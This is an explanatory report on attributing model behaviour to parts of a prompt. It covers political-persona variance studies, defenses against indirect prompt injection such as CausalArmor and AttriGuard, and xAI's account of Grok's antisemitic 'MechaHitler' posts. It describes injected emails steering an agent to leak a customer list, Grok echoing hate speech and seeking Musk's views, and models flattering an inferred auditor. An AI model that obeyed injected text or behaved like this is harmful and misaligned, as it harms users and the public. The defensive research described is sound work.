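7 models × 13 versions × 70 questions × 10 runs = 63,700 answers.

The models had to choose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Bućan and colleagues converted the labels into scores from 0 to 100 on several political axes. On the economic axis, the persona explained 88.2% of the variance, the choice of model 2.5% and their interaction 8.4%. On the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition, the corresponding shares were 93.1%, 0.7% and 5.1%.

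To test whether the length of a system prompt alone changes the answers, Bućan and colleagues also gave DeepSeek a neutral persona of 228 words, as long as the radical ones. It moved the model 3.9 points from its baseline, compared with an average of 37.8 points for the radical personas, so the radical personas' effect came almost entirely from their content.

Even within this experiment, whether the models seem easier to steer left or right could depend on whether we measure how far they moved or how close they came to the target. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models an average of 52.0 points, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 37.8, but most of the models started on the left and had further to go to reach the right-wing target. The left-wing persona brought them within 7.9 points of its target, and the right-wing one within 11.5.

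The experiment had no factor for the user's message, in which only the quiz question varied. The analysis appears to have averaged over the questions before dividing the variance, because the residual is only about 1%. Fu and colleagues kept their items separate, which left a residual of around 60%. Averaging over the items would remove nearly all of that residual and raise the persona's share for DeepSeek from 24.9% to about 64%, without any change in the model's answers.

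### How the range of prompts sets the shares

Nearly the same test has also produced the opposite result. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also gave the same quiz to seven models, but they used no personas and varied only the instructions before each question, in ten wordings meant to be equivalent.

| | What varied in the prompt | Prompt's share, economic axis | Model's share |
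|---|---|---|---|
| Bućan and colleagues | 12 political personas and a version without one | 88.2% | 2.5% |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | ten neutral wordings | 0.4% | 98.1% |

The two studies tested different sets of models, but that is unlikely to explain such a reversal. Bućan and colleagues attribute it to the choice of what to vary, and a small calculation supports their explanation. Suppose two models' scores always differ by 4 points, so each is 2 points from their average and the variance between them is 2² = 4. Suppose also that two versions of the prompt move both scores up or down by the same amount.

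| Movement caused by the prompt | Variance from the prompt | Variance from the model | Prompt's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point up or down | 1 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 points up or down | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points up or down | 100 | 4 | 96% | 4% |

The models differ by the same amount in every row. The share due to this difference falls from 80% to 4% only because the experimenter chose stronger prompts, and the effect grows with the square of the movement.

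Applying this to the economic axis in the persona experiment shows roughly how sensitive its result is. If every persona had moved every model one-tenth as far, the variance from the personas and from the interaction would have been one-hundredth as large. With the rest unchanged, the personas would have explained about 20% of the variance and the choice of model about 56%.

The shares also depend on how often each version appears, as in the earlier three-part example. If only one prompt in a hundred contained a persona, the prompt's share in the last row would drop from 96% to 20%.

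Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' high share of the variance is "partly by construction", because they designed the personas to span the political range. They argue that the model's low share is not, since a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. But a model can resist the personas without raising that share. Suppose one model moves between +10 and −10 as the persona changes, and another always stays at 0. Both average 0, so the choice of model has an eta squared of 0, and the difference in how they respond to the personas appears as an interaction that accounts for half the variance. Better evidence that no model resisted is that the interaction was small in their data and that even the least responsive model moved 24 points on average.

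*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models the same policy questions with a default prompt, and again with a statement that the asker was a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. All six leaned left by default, and the conservative identity shifted the answers considerably. The study raises the possibility that default answers already depend on who the model infers is asking. If so, a prompt with no persona or identity is not a neutral baseline, and shifts measured from it may look larger in one direction than the other.

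### Justifying the range

The range of prompts to test depends on the audit's question. An outside auditor who wants to know what any operator could make a model say needs personas as extreme as those of Bućan and colleagues. A company that always uses the same system prompt needs to vary the text around it instead. In both cases, the auditor must be able to explain the choice of prompts.

One approach is to separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, divide the variance in a numerical answer *v* into three shares, where *I* is the user's intent and *p* the exact prompt:

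intent = Var( E[*v* | *I*] ) / Var(*v*)

phrasing = E[ Var( E[*v* | *p*] | *I* ) ] / Var(*v*)

residual = E[ Var(*v* | *p*) ] / Var(*v*).

The intent share is eta squared again. The phrasing share measures how much the average answer changes between wordings of the same request, including any interaction between wording and intent. The residual is the variation between repeated runs. Suppose a model estimates how many trucks a move requires. It answers 2 on average for a small move and 4 for a large one, a variance of 1. Rewording shifts either average up or down by 0.5, which adds 0.25, and repeated runs add 0.75. The total variance is 2, so the intent share is 50%, the phrasing share 12.5% and the residual 37.5%.

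Kunievsky and Evans produced wordings with the same meaning by translating each question through two other languages and back into English. They made 500 versions, used GPT-4o-mini to check that the intent was unchanged, and kept the 50 that differed most. Each task had three intents, such as three numbers of boxes to move, and 50 answers per prompt, or 7,500 answers. They tested five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The residual was the largest share on average for every model, and the largest model generally had the highest intent share.

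A low phrasing share is not always a good sign. When Llama 3.1 8B estimated the number of trucks, rewording explained only about 0.4% of the variance, but the estimates were stable partly because the number of boxes, which should have mattered, also had little effect.

Bućan and colleagues wrote one text for each direction and strength, so their figures can't separate the effect of a persona's politics from the effect of its wording. An auditor could address this by treating each persona or system rule as an intent and writing several versions of it. The shares would still depend on the auditor's choices. Keeping the 50 most different wordings raises the phrasing share, and choosing widely spaced numbers of boxes raises the intent share, just as radical personas raise the system prompt's share.

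In *specification-curve analysis*, a method from social science, the analyst lists every version of a study that a reasonable researcher might have run and reports the results of all of them. Crainic, Yee and Koh applied it to models playing survey respondents in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. Their list covered the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature (which sets how random the answers are) and number of worked examples, for a total of 2,592 combinations across six models and three questions from a 2024 US election survey.

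The expected difference between Democratic and Republican personas appeared in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases for the three questions, so it did not depend much on the prompt. The ranking of the factors varied by question, which a single figure for "the influence of the prompt" would not have shown. The framing explained 16.0% of the variance for gun control and the model explained 6.5%, but the model explained the most for the other two questions.

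The list can still be biased, especially if the researcher writes it after seeing some results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,430 defensible versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Some versions showed no effect or a reversed one, and others showed an effect stronger than is typical in people. A researcher could support either conclusion by reporting only a suitable subset. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, prevents this. For a prompt audit, the plan should name the versions of each part, how often each one appears, and the output that will decide the result.

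## Tracing an agent's action to injected text

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's emails, and the assistant then proposes to send a customer list to an outside address. The operator's software can still block the action, but it has only seconds to work out whether the user's request or one of the emails caused it. Allowing such actions lets strangers steer the agent, an attack known as *indirect prompt injection*, but blocking too many actions makes the agent useless. Two defenses published in early 2026, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, use attribution to make this decision while the agent is running. Both stopped nearly all the standard attacks in their own tests, but they have more difficulty with legitimate actions that depend on outside text.

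### CausalArmor: the user's request against each tool result

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's context into the user's request, trusted text from the operator, and untrusted spans. The trusted text, which the method never removes, includes the system prompt, policies and tool descriptions. Each tool result, such as a web page or an email, is one untrusted span.

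CausalArmor runs its check only when the agent proposes a *privileged* action, such as sending a message, writing a file or executing code. Searching and reading go ahead unchecked. For a proposed action *Y*, the score of a part *X* is a leave-one-out score,

Δ(*X*) = [ log P(*Y* | full context) − log P(*Y* | context without *X*) ] / length of *Y* in tokens.

The action stays fixed, so the calculation needs no sampled answers. Dividing by the length keeps long tool calls from getting larger scores than short ones. CausalArmor flags a span *S* if

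Δ(*S*) > Δ(user's request) − τ,

where the operator chooses the margin τ. With τ = 0, the rule flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does.

Here is an invented example with two proposed actions, each 20 tokens long:

| Proposed action | Log P, full context | Without the request | Without the email | Score of the request | Score of the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
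| Save the summary | −4 | −24 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Send the customer list | −4 | −6 | −24 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With τ = 0, CausalArmor flags the email only when the agent proposes to send the list. Raising τ to 0.9 lowers the threshold for the summary from 1.0 to 0.1, so CausalArmor flags the email for that harmless action too. With a very large τ, it flags every tool result.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them instead. This assumes that the same text influences both models. Kim and colleagues could not check this by comparing the small model's scores with those of a closed agent model, so they tried stand-ins of various sizes with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent and counted successful attacks. Stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters gave nearly perfect protection, and those above 8 billion caught most attacks.

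When CausalArmor flags tool results, another model rewrites them, with instructions to remove any commands and keep the facts relevant to the user's request. CausalArmor then substitutes a placeholder for the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged result, because the agent may already have copied the injected goal into its plan. The agent then chooses its action again. Without the placeholder, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

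### Security, completed tasks and delay

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and attackers' instructions can appear in the tool results. The table compares CausalArmor with no defense and with PromptArmor, which has a language model clean every tool result. The attack figures are ranges over three styles of attack, and the last two columns are for runs without an attack.

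| Agent model | Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 7.1–32.5% | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0–0.6% | 41.2% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.4–0.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | none | 2.3–19.0% | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0% | 74.2% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 0–0.5% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 5.1–8.9% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
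| | PromptArmor | 0.1–0.3% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 0–0.1% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

Checking before cleaning gave about the same security as cleaning everything, with less delay and more completed tasks. Kim and colleagues describe the completion rate as close to that of an undefended agent. This overstates the result for the two stronger models, which lost six or seven percentage points. But six points is only about six of the 97 tasks, and the small gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

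They also ran 115 retail tasks from DoomArena, where another language model follows the conversation and adapts its injections to what is said. The defense cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and the time taken rose by 38%. With PiGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, 5.6% of attacks succeeded and only 55.1% of tasks were completed.

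Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk. Let β be the lead, in log probability, of the authorized action over any malicious one when the cleaned text is absent, and let γ be the further lead when the cleaned text is present. Each malicious action then has a probability of at most e^−(β+γ). Over *T* steps with *K* possible malicious actions,

P(successful attack) ≤ *T* × *K* × e^−(β+γ).

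For ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is about 0.2% with a combined lead of 10, but with a combined lead of 3 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The proof assumes that the lead exists at every step, which requires the check to have flagged any injection and the cleaning to have worked, so it can't show how often either fails.

### AttriGuard: a second run in which outside text can't give orders

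*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies a tool call as *observation-driven* if producing it requires more influence from untrusted tool results than the user's task warrants, and as *intent-supported* otherwise. Untrusted results may therefore influence a legitimate call, as long as they don't supply the reason for making it.

To make this measurable, He and colleagues imagine a version of the context in which the tool results still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. The *control effect* of the outside text on a call *c* is

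log P(*c* | original context) − log P(*c* | context with facts only).

If the call's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.01, the control effect is log 90, or 4.5. If it falls only to 0.80, the effect is 0.12. CausalArmor's score compares the original context with one that omits the entire tool result, including its facts.

AttriGuard approximates the comparison without probabilities, so it works with closed models. A language model rewrites each new tool result to weaken anything that could act as a command. For example, it turns "You should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. AttriGuard then gives the agent the rewritten results and its original past actions, and asks for the next action again. Keeping the past actions fixed stops the two runs from diverging for unrelated reasons.

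A proposed call passes if the second run contains the same call with the same arguments. If the second run uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call is consistent with the user's task. If the second run doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues. The judge allows for chance variation between the two runs. Requiring an exact match lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini completed from 70.6% to 64.7%.

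The rewritten text serves only as a check. An approved call takes its arguments from the original text, because rewriting can damage details the task needs. When GPT-4.1-mini worked from the rewritten text alone, every attack in that test also failed, but the model completed only 61.8% of tasks.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks to 0%. The share of tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini's improvement may have little to do with security, since AttriGuard also instructs the agent to make independent tool calls together. CaMeL, a stricter system that plans without seeing outside text, also stopped every attack, but Gemini completed only 38.0% of tasks with it.

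AttriGuard's 0% doesn't show that it is safer than CausalArmor. For that test, He and colleagues removed 62 of the 944 attack cases (7%) because the attacker only wanted to change the agent's text or because the user had let outside content determine the decision. CausalArmor let through less than 1% of attacks, so the choice of cases could easily account for the difference. AttriGuard was slower in the available timings. Under attack, it almost tripled the time per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds, while CausalArmor roughly doubled it with the same model under a different attack.

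In a harder test of AttriGuard, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defense and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defenses they tested. Allowing 500 attempts with Gemini did not change the 6.6% rate. In every successful case, the attacker's goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task, so it was unclear whose intention the action served.

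### When a legitimate action needs outside text

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Maria's email, and that address appears nowhere else in the prompt. Deleting the email makes the correct action very unlikely, so the email gets a high leave-one-out score even though it contains no command. The database agent in the tool-ablation study showed the same problem, because deleting its translator also deleted the column names the translator had supplied.

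Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured how much this matters. They built 24 cases in which an agent takes an authorized action, such as paying Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other a legitimate tool does. The action, its effect and the user's permission are the same in both. They then subtracted the untrusted text's score from the user's score, using Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B separately. They had to reconstruct CausalArmor's score from the published description because the code was unavailable.

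Moving the account number to the tool made all 24 actions look more like attacks with both models. The difference in scores fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as paying Mallory, lowered it by another 0.53 and 0.46. On average, the harmless change in where the number came from lowered the difference about twice as much as the switch to an unauthorized action.

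No threshold solved the problem, because one strict enough to avoid flagging any authorized action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. Lookups of this kind also occur in ordinary work. Among 29 privileged decisions from benign benchmark tasks, the user's request had the higher score in 75% of cases when the user had given the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, but the result conflicts with CausalArmor's premise that the user's request dominates when there is no attack.

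CausalArmor can still complete such an action. After the flag, the cleaning model removes instructions and keeps relevant facts. If it keeps Maria's address, the agent proposes the same email again, and the false alarm only delays the email. If it removes the address, the task fails. Ahad and colleagues' experiment with the 24 cases tested the score but not the cleaning, so it shows that false alarms are likely but not how many tasks fail because of them.

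AttriGuard makes this separation before deciding whether to block a call. The second run still contains Maria's address, and the user's request still gives the reason to send the contract, so the agent should still make the call. In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, however, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. The 95% interval for the difference (unauthorized minus authorized) runs from −36 to +15 percentage points, so the data don't show that AttriGuard distinguished the two kinds overall. The model that judges mismatched calls blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it received and 66% of the authorized ones, but fewer unauthorized calls reached it.

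The outcome was better when Ahad and colleagues let agents continue after a block. On 14 natural tasks with conflicting outside text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The authorized outcome rose from 38 runs to 47, though this could be chance. The runs also showed whether agents recovered from a block, which an evaluation that stops at the block can't measure. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases, but after it blocked an authorized call, the agent did so in none of 9.

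Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, avoid some of the difficulty by asking why the agent chose one tool over another. At each step, the agent also predicts which tools it might use next. If it then proposes an unexpected one, ActGuard removes passages of outside text one at a time and calculates

fall in support for the proposed tool − fall in support for the expected tool.

Support for a tool is the log probability of its name, divided by the name's length. If removing a passage lowers support for the proposed tool by 2 and raises support for the expected one by 1, the passage's score is 2 − (−1) = 3. An address needed for an email should score low, because it affects the contents of the call more than the choice of tool. When the proposed tool is the expected one, ActGuard instead finds the passages that the call's arguments came from. In both cases, a verifier model must confirm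 that a passage contains an injected instruction before ActGuard hides it, so supplying an address does not by itself count as an attack.

A rule can also check whether an action is allowed without estimating what influenced it. *ContrAgent*, the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), blocks an action with side effects if its target came from a tool result and isn't one the task allows. The monitor takes 0.16 milliseconds per call. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 11.1% of attacks succeeded when the monitor had no help in recognizing injected text. However, someone has to define the allowed targets, and the rule covers only harmful actions with a suspicious target.

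Some requests remain ambiguous under any of these methods. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, and a stranger can edit the file, the user has literally authorized the stranger's items. He et al. exclude such cases from AttriGuard's aims. The assistant told to deal with everything in the inbox presents nearly the same problem. Attribution can show that an email led it to forward the customer list, but not whether the user had authorized that.

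### A check at every action and an audit before release

An agent may propose a dozen privileged actions in one task, and the user waits during every check. Each check only has to explain one action in one context, which is what local methods do. With eight tool results, CausalArmor scores ten versions of the context: the full one, one without the user's request, and eight that each leave out one result. A small model can process all ten in a single batch. Testing every combination of the request and the eight results would take 512 contexts, and the two-matrix Sobol scheme with a base sample of 1,000 would take 11,000.

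AttriGuard needs only one extra run of the agent per step, regardless of the number of tool results, plus the rewriting and sometimes the judge. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) ran AttriGuard from its published code and counted four model calls per verdict.

A small error rate adds up when the check runs at every action. If a legitimate call has a 98% chance of passing, a task with 18 calls has a 70% chance of finishing without a false alarm. This may be why Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 points on AgentDojo's travel tasks, some of which take 18 calls. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. They also warn that updates to the rewriting model could change the results, and that facts and commands are hard to separate in code. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone, because its score can miss influences that deleting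 one part at a time doesn't reveal, and its protection depends on the cleaning model and the stand-in model. They recommend also asking users to confirm risky actions and giving tools as few permissions as possible.

A global audit before release can find influences that don't show up in the current context. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action. Each task had eight removable pieces of context, such as the user's goal, a trusted record or an outdated note. In one task, the user authorized two bags of luggage, but an old preference said four. Qwen3-4B answered two. When the experimenters removed the authorization, it answered four, and when they also removed the old preference, it answered two again. A check on the full prompt would probably have found the old preference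 harmless, because the answer was already right. The audit showed that the preference could determine the answer if the authorization was missing, for example after a failed lookup.

In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models, the model answered correctly with the full prompt, incorrectly after one valid piece of evidence was removed, and correctly again after the unauthorized competing text was also removed. Liao and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke such conflicts, so this figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in use.

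They also tested whether agents respect labels. To an otherwise sound prompt, they added a statement that pointed to the wrong action and labeled it either as a trusted current record or as untrusted outside text. Five models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases without the statement, 12.2% with the trusted label and 9.5% with the untrusted one, so the untrusted label reduced the statement's influence but didn't remove it. An explicit policy about which sources could decide the action also helped. Without it, the models chose wrongly in 14.9% of cases when given the untrusted statement. An operator can use such results to reword the system prompt or to decide which actions should always need the user's confirmation.

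To study interactions, Liao and colleagues scored all 256 combinations of the eight pieces for each of the 450 tasks, or 115,200 prompts per model. Averaged over the combinations, unauthorized competing text had a share of the interactions 2.7 percentage points larger than chance would predict. This excess disappeared near the full prompt. It also disappeared when they compared this text with authorized text that competed in the same way, so it may reflect the conflict between statements rather than the unauthorized text's lack of authority.

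Liao and colleagues reduced the work for contexts of 12 and 16 pieces by first testing pieces one at a time and in pairs, but they did not show that this scales to long agent runs with changing memory and repeated tool calls.

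## Grok in July 2025: finding the lines that caused the posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a few outdated lines that a software update had added to its own prompt for Grok, whereas the attacks on email agents used instructions that strangers had hidden in outside text. xAI said it had identified the lines by ablation. Its explanation is plausible, but it didn't publish the measurements behind it.

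X users tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies publicly. According to xAI's statement, which *groks instructies* reproduces in full, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added eleven retired instructions to Grok's intended ones. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update.

Many of Grok's replies were to hostile posts. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) describes a troll account with a Jewish surname that called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending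 a second Holocaust.

### The three lines

xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three "operative lines". The letters in this table are only for reference:

| | What the line told Grok to do |
|---|---|
| O | tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct |
| T | understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the reply |
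| H | reply like a human, keep it engaging, and don't repeat what the post already contains |

xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. It said line T in particular made Grok follow the earlier posts when it should have refused.

Some of the other eight lines look just as suspicious. One told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for bold and unconcerned with approval, and another told it to be extremely skeptical of mainstream media. Someone who only read the prompt might have blamed those lines. An ablation can correct such a guess, but xAI didn't publish the details an outsider would need to check its result. It didn't say how many replies it generated, which threads it used, or how often the replies were antisemitic with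 and without each line. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether an "operative" line raised the share of antisemitic replies from 5% to 60% or only from 50% to 60%. xAI also didn't say whether it deleted lines one at a time, deleted them in groups, or added them one at a time to a clean prompt.

xAI then deleted all eleven lines and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. Replaying real failures is a sensible test, but it needs a comparison with the old prompt. If Grok failed on a thread one time in five, a single replay would come out clean four times in five even with the lines still in place.

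The eleven lines can't explain everything Grok posted that week. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood that another outlet had reported on Sunday, July 6, the day before the update. xAI had also changed its published prompt that weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". eWeek reports several more edits between Sunday and Tuesday.

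Outsiders, including the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (*14 posts tagged “grok”*), at first suspected this published line. Two days later, xAI blamed text that had never appeared in its published prompts. Anyone testing the published version would have tested a different prompt from the one that failed.

xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. Willison quotes an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a change to the system prompt doesn't push other models into Nazism, so even if the prompt unlocked the behavior, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. Both could be right, since the replies could have depended on the prompt and the model together. Giving the same lines and threads to several models would test this.

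The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at various times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By the July 11 version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. This controlled comparison is good evidence that prompt edits can shift the political slant of Grok's answers. But it used survey questions, without the hostile threads that xAI considered part of the cause of the posts.

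### What harmless posts would have missed

Lines T and H are both instructions to adapt to the post Grok is answering, so their effect depends on the post. In xAI's explanation, the antisemitic replies therefore came from an interaction between the system prompt and user content. If someone asks for a pancake recipe in a friendly tone, a bot that reflects the tone gives a friendly answer. An auditor who tested only such posts would find no antisemitic replies with or without the lines, and would conclude that the lines were safe.

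A fault two months earlier was much easier to find. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an unauthorized change to the prompt had instructed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Because the change affected replies on so many subjects, even a small set of harmless test posts would probably have exposed it.

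Testing on a random sample of real posts can miss antisemitic replies if hostile threads are rare. Suppose one post in a hundred belongs to a hostile thread, and the bot gives an antisemitic reply to 20% of those posts. The overall rate is 0.2%, so a test on 500 random posts has a 37% chance of finding none. A test on 100 posts from hostile threads would find about 20. xAI said its usual tests cover the range of personas on X, but it didn't say whether the July 7 update had gone through them.

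The test should still include harmless posts for comparison. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. If Grok also produced them in reply to neutral posts, reflecting the user's tone can't fully explain them.

### When either of two lines is enough

Lines T and H contain overlapping instructions. Suppose that on a hostile thread either line is enough to produce an antisemitic reply, and that line O has no effect. If the auditor deletes only T or only H, the antisemitic replies continue because the other line remains. Deleting only O also changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore finds no effect for any of the three lines, although deleting T and H together would have stopped the replies.

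Grok's prompt may have had more such overlaps. The published line about politically incorrect claims resembles line O, as do the lines about being "based" and skeptical. xAI may have ruled out some of these lines as causes only because others were still in the prompt.

This blind spot leads some attribution methods to identify the wrong cause rather than none. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends a leave-one-out method to decide whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's training. If no single deletion makes the answer less likely, it attributes the answer to training. Two redundant lines in the prompt would give the same result, so an investigator who followed this rule would blame the model for something the prompt had caused.

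Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by how much information it gives about the output beyond what the other parts give. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. They consider this an advantage because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. In their introductory example, two people give a walker the same directions to a café, and Sengupta and colleagues want the first person to get the credit for the correct turn, but their theorem implies that neither gets any. If a prompt contained a harmful instruction twice, both copies would likewise score zero, so the score wouldn't identify either as a cause of the output.

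Delta debugging, a method programmers use, does better. As *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* explains, it tests subsets of the circumstances behind a failure until it reaches one in which every remaining circumstance is needed. A simple version for Grok would delete lines one at a time, leaving each one out if the bad replies continued. Deleting O and then T doesn't stop the replies, but deleting H as well does, so H stays in the prompt. This shows that H is enough to cause the behavior. In the opposite order, the search would have found T. Deleting only H or only T from the full prompt doesn't stop the replies, so the auditor has to remove the line the search finds and search again until the failure no longer occurs.

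### All eight combinations

With three lines, the auditor can simply test every combination. The table shows whether Grok would give an antisemitic reply on a hostile thread under three invented explanations:

| Lines in the prompt | T or H is enough | All three are needed | O is needed, plus T or H |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| O | no | no | no |
| T | yes | no | no |
| H | yes | no | no |
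| O and T | yes | no | yes |
| O and H | yes | no | yes |
| T and H | yes | no | no |
| O, T and H | yes | yes | yes |

Deleting one line at a time uses only the last four rows. In those rows, no line looks responsible under the first explanation, every line does under the second, and only O does under the third, even though O does nothing without T or H. Adding one line at a time to a clean prompt uses the first four rows. There, T and H each have a visible effect under the first explanation, but no line does under the other two. Each explanation has a different pattern over the whole table.

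xAI's naming of all three lines would fit the second explanation if it had deleted them singly. It would also fit a case the table leaves out, in which each line makes bad replies somewhat more likely.

Testing each of the eight combinations on several kinds of post, as in the political-stance experiments, shows which kinds the lines affect. Four kinds would be a reasonable start: harmless posts, angry posts without hate speech, threads that already contain hate speech, and direct requests for an extremist opinion. That gives 32 conditions. With 90 replies per condition, enough to detect a change from 50% to 70%, the test takes 2,880 replies. Each condition should include many different threads.

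Sobol indices from such a test would also show that T and H are redundant. Suppose either T or H is enough, each line is present in half of the prompts, and half of the posts are hostile. The total index is then 0.80 for the kind of post, 0.27 each for T and H, and 0 for O, whereas leave-one-out at the full prompt gave both T and H zero.

Testing every combination of the eleven lines would take 2,048 combinations for each kind of post, but an auditor can test a balanced subset instead. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment with four optional components of a coding agent. The core of the experiment was 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that interactions between two components couldn't distort the estimate of any component's main effect. The same type of design needs 32 combinations for eleven lines. It can't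 distinguish some interactions from others, so the overlap between T and H might look like an interaction between two different lines. An auditor could tell them apart by testing the suspected pairs directly.

Experiments of this size are affordable. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into 56 blocks, 22 of which could be removed without breaking the tools or security rules. Mason removed these one at a time, then in combinations that covered every pair. The whole study, with four models and four languages, took 19,118 calls and cost about $69.

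Removing any block from the English prompt made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well on average, but removing most of the blocks from a Spanish translation improved its performance. Mason ran each test only three times, and the model sometimes graded its own answers, so the figures for single blocks are uncertain. Language could matter for Grok too, because one of the eleven lines was an instruction to reply in the language of the post, and users reported tirades in several languages.

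### A fix is weaker evidence than it looks

Days later, xAI had to explain another fault. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk, and guessed that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

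xAI gave a similar explanation on July 15. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for the views of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" in place of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Even if the new line stopped the searches, that wouldn't confirm xAI's explanation. A line against relying on Musk's views might stop them whether they came from an inference about the company, a habit learned in training, or a hidden instruction to check Musk's posts. Likewise, in the earlier three-part example, adding the system rule stops the leak, even though the request to send the data came from the injected instruction.

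To test the explanation, an auditor has to change the suspected cause and leave the new line out. The prompt began by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. The auditor could replace xAI with an invented company and count how often the model still searched for Musk's views. A large drop would support xAI's account. If nothing changed, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might also have learned in training who built it.

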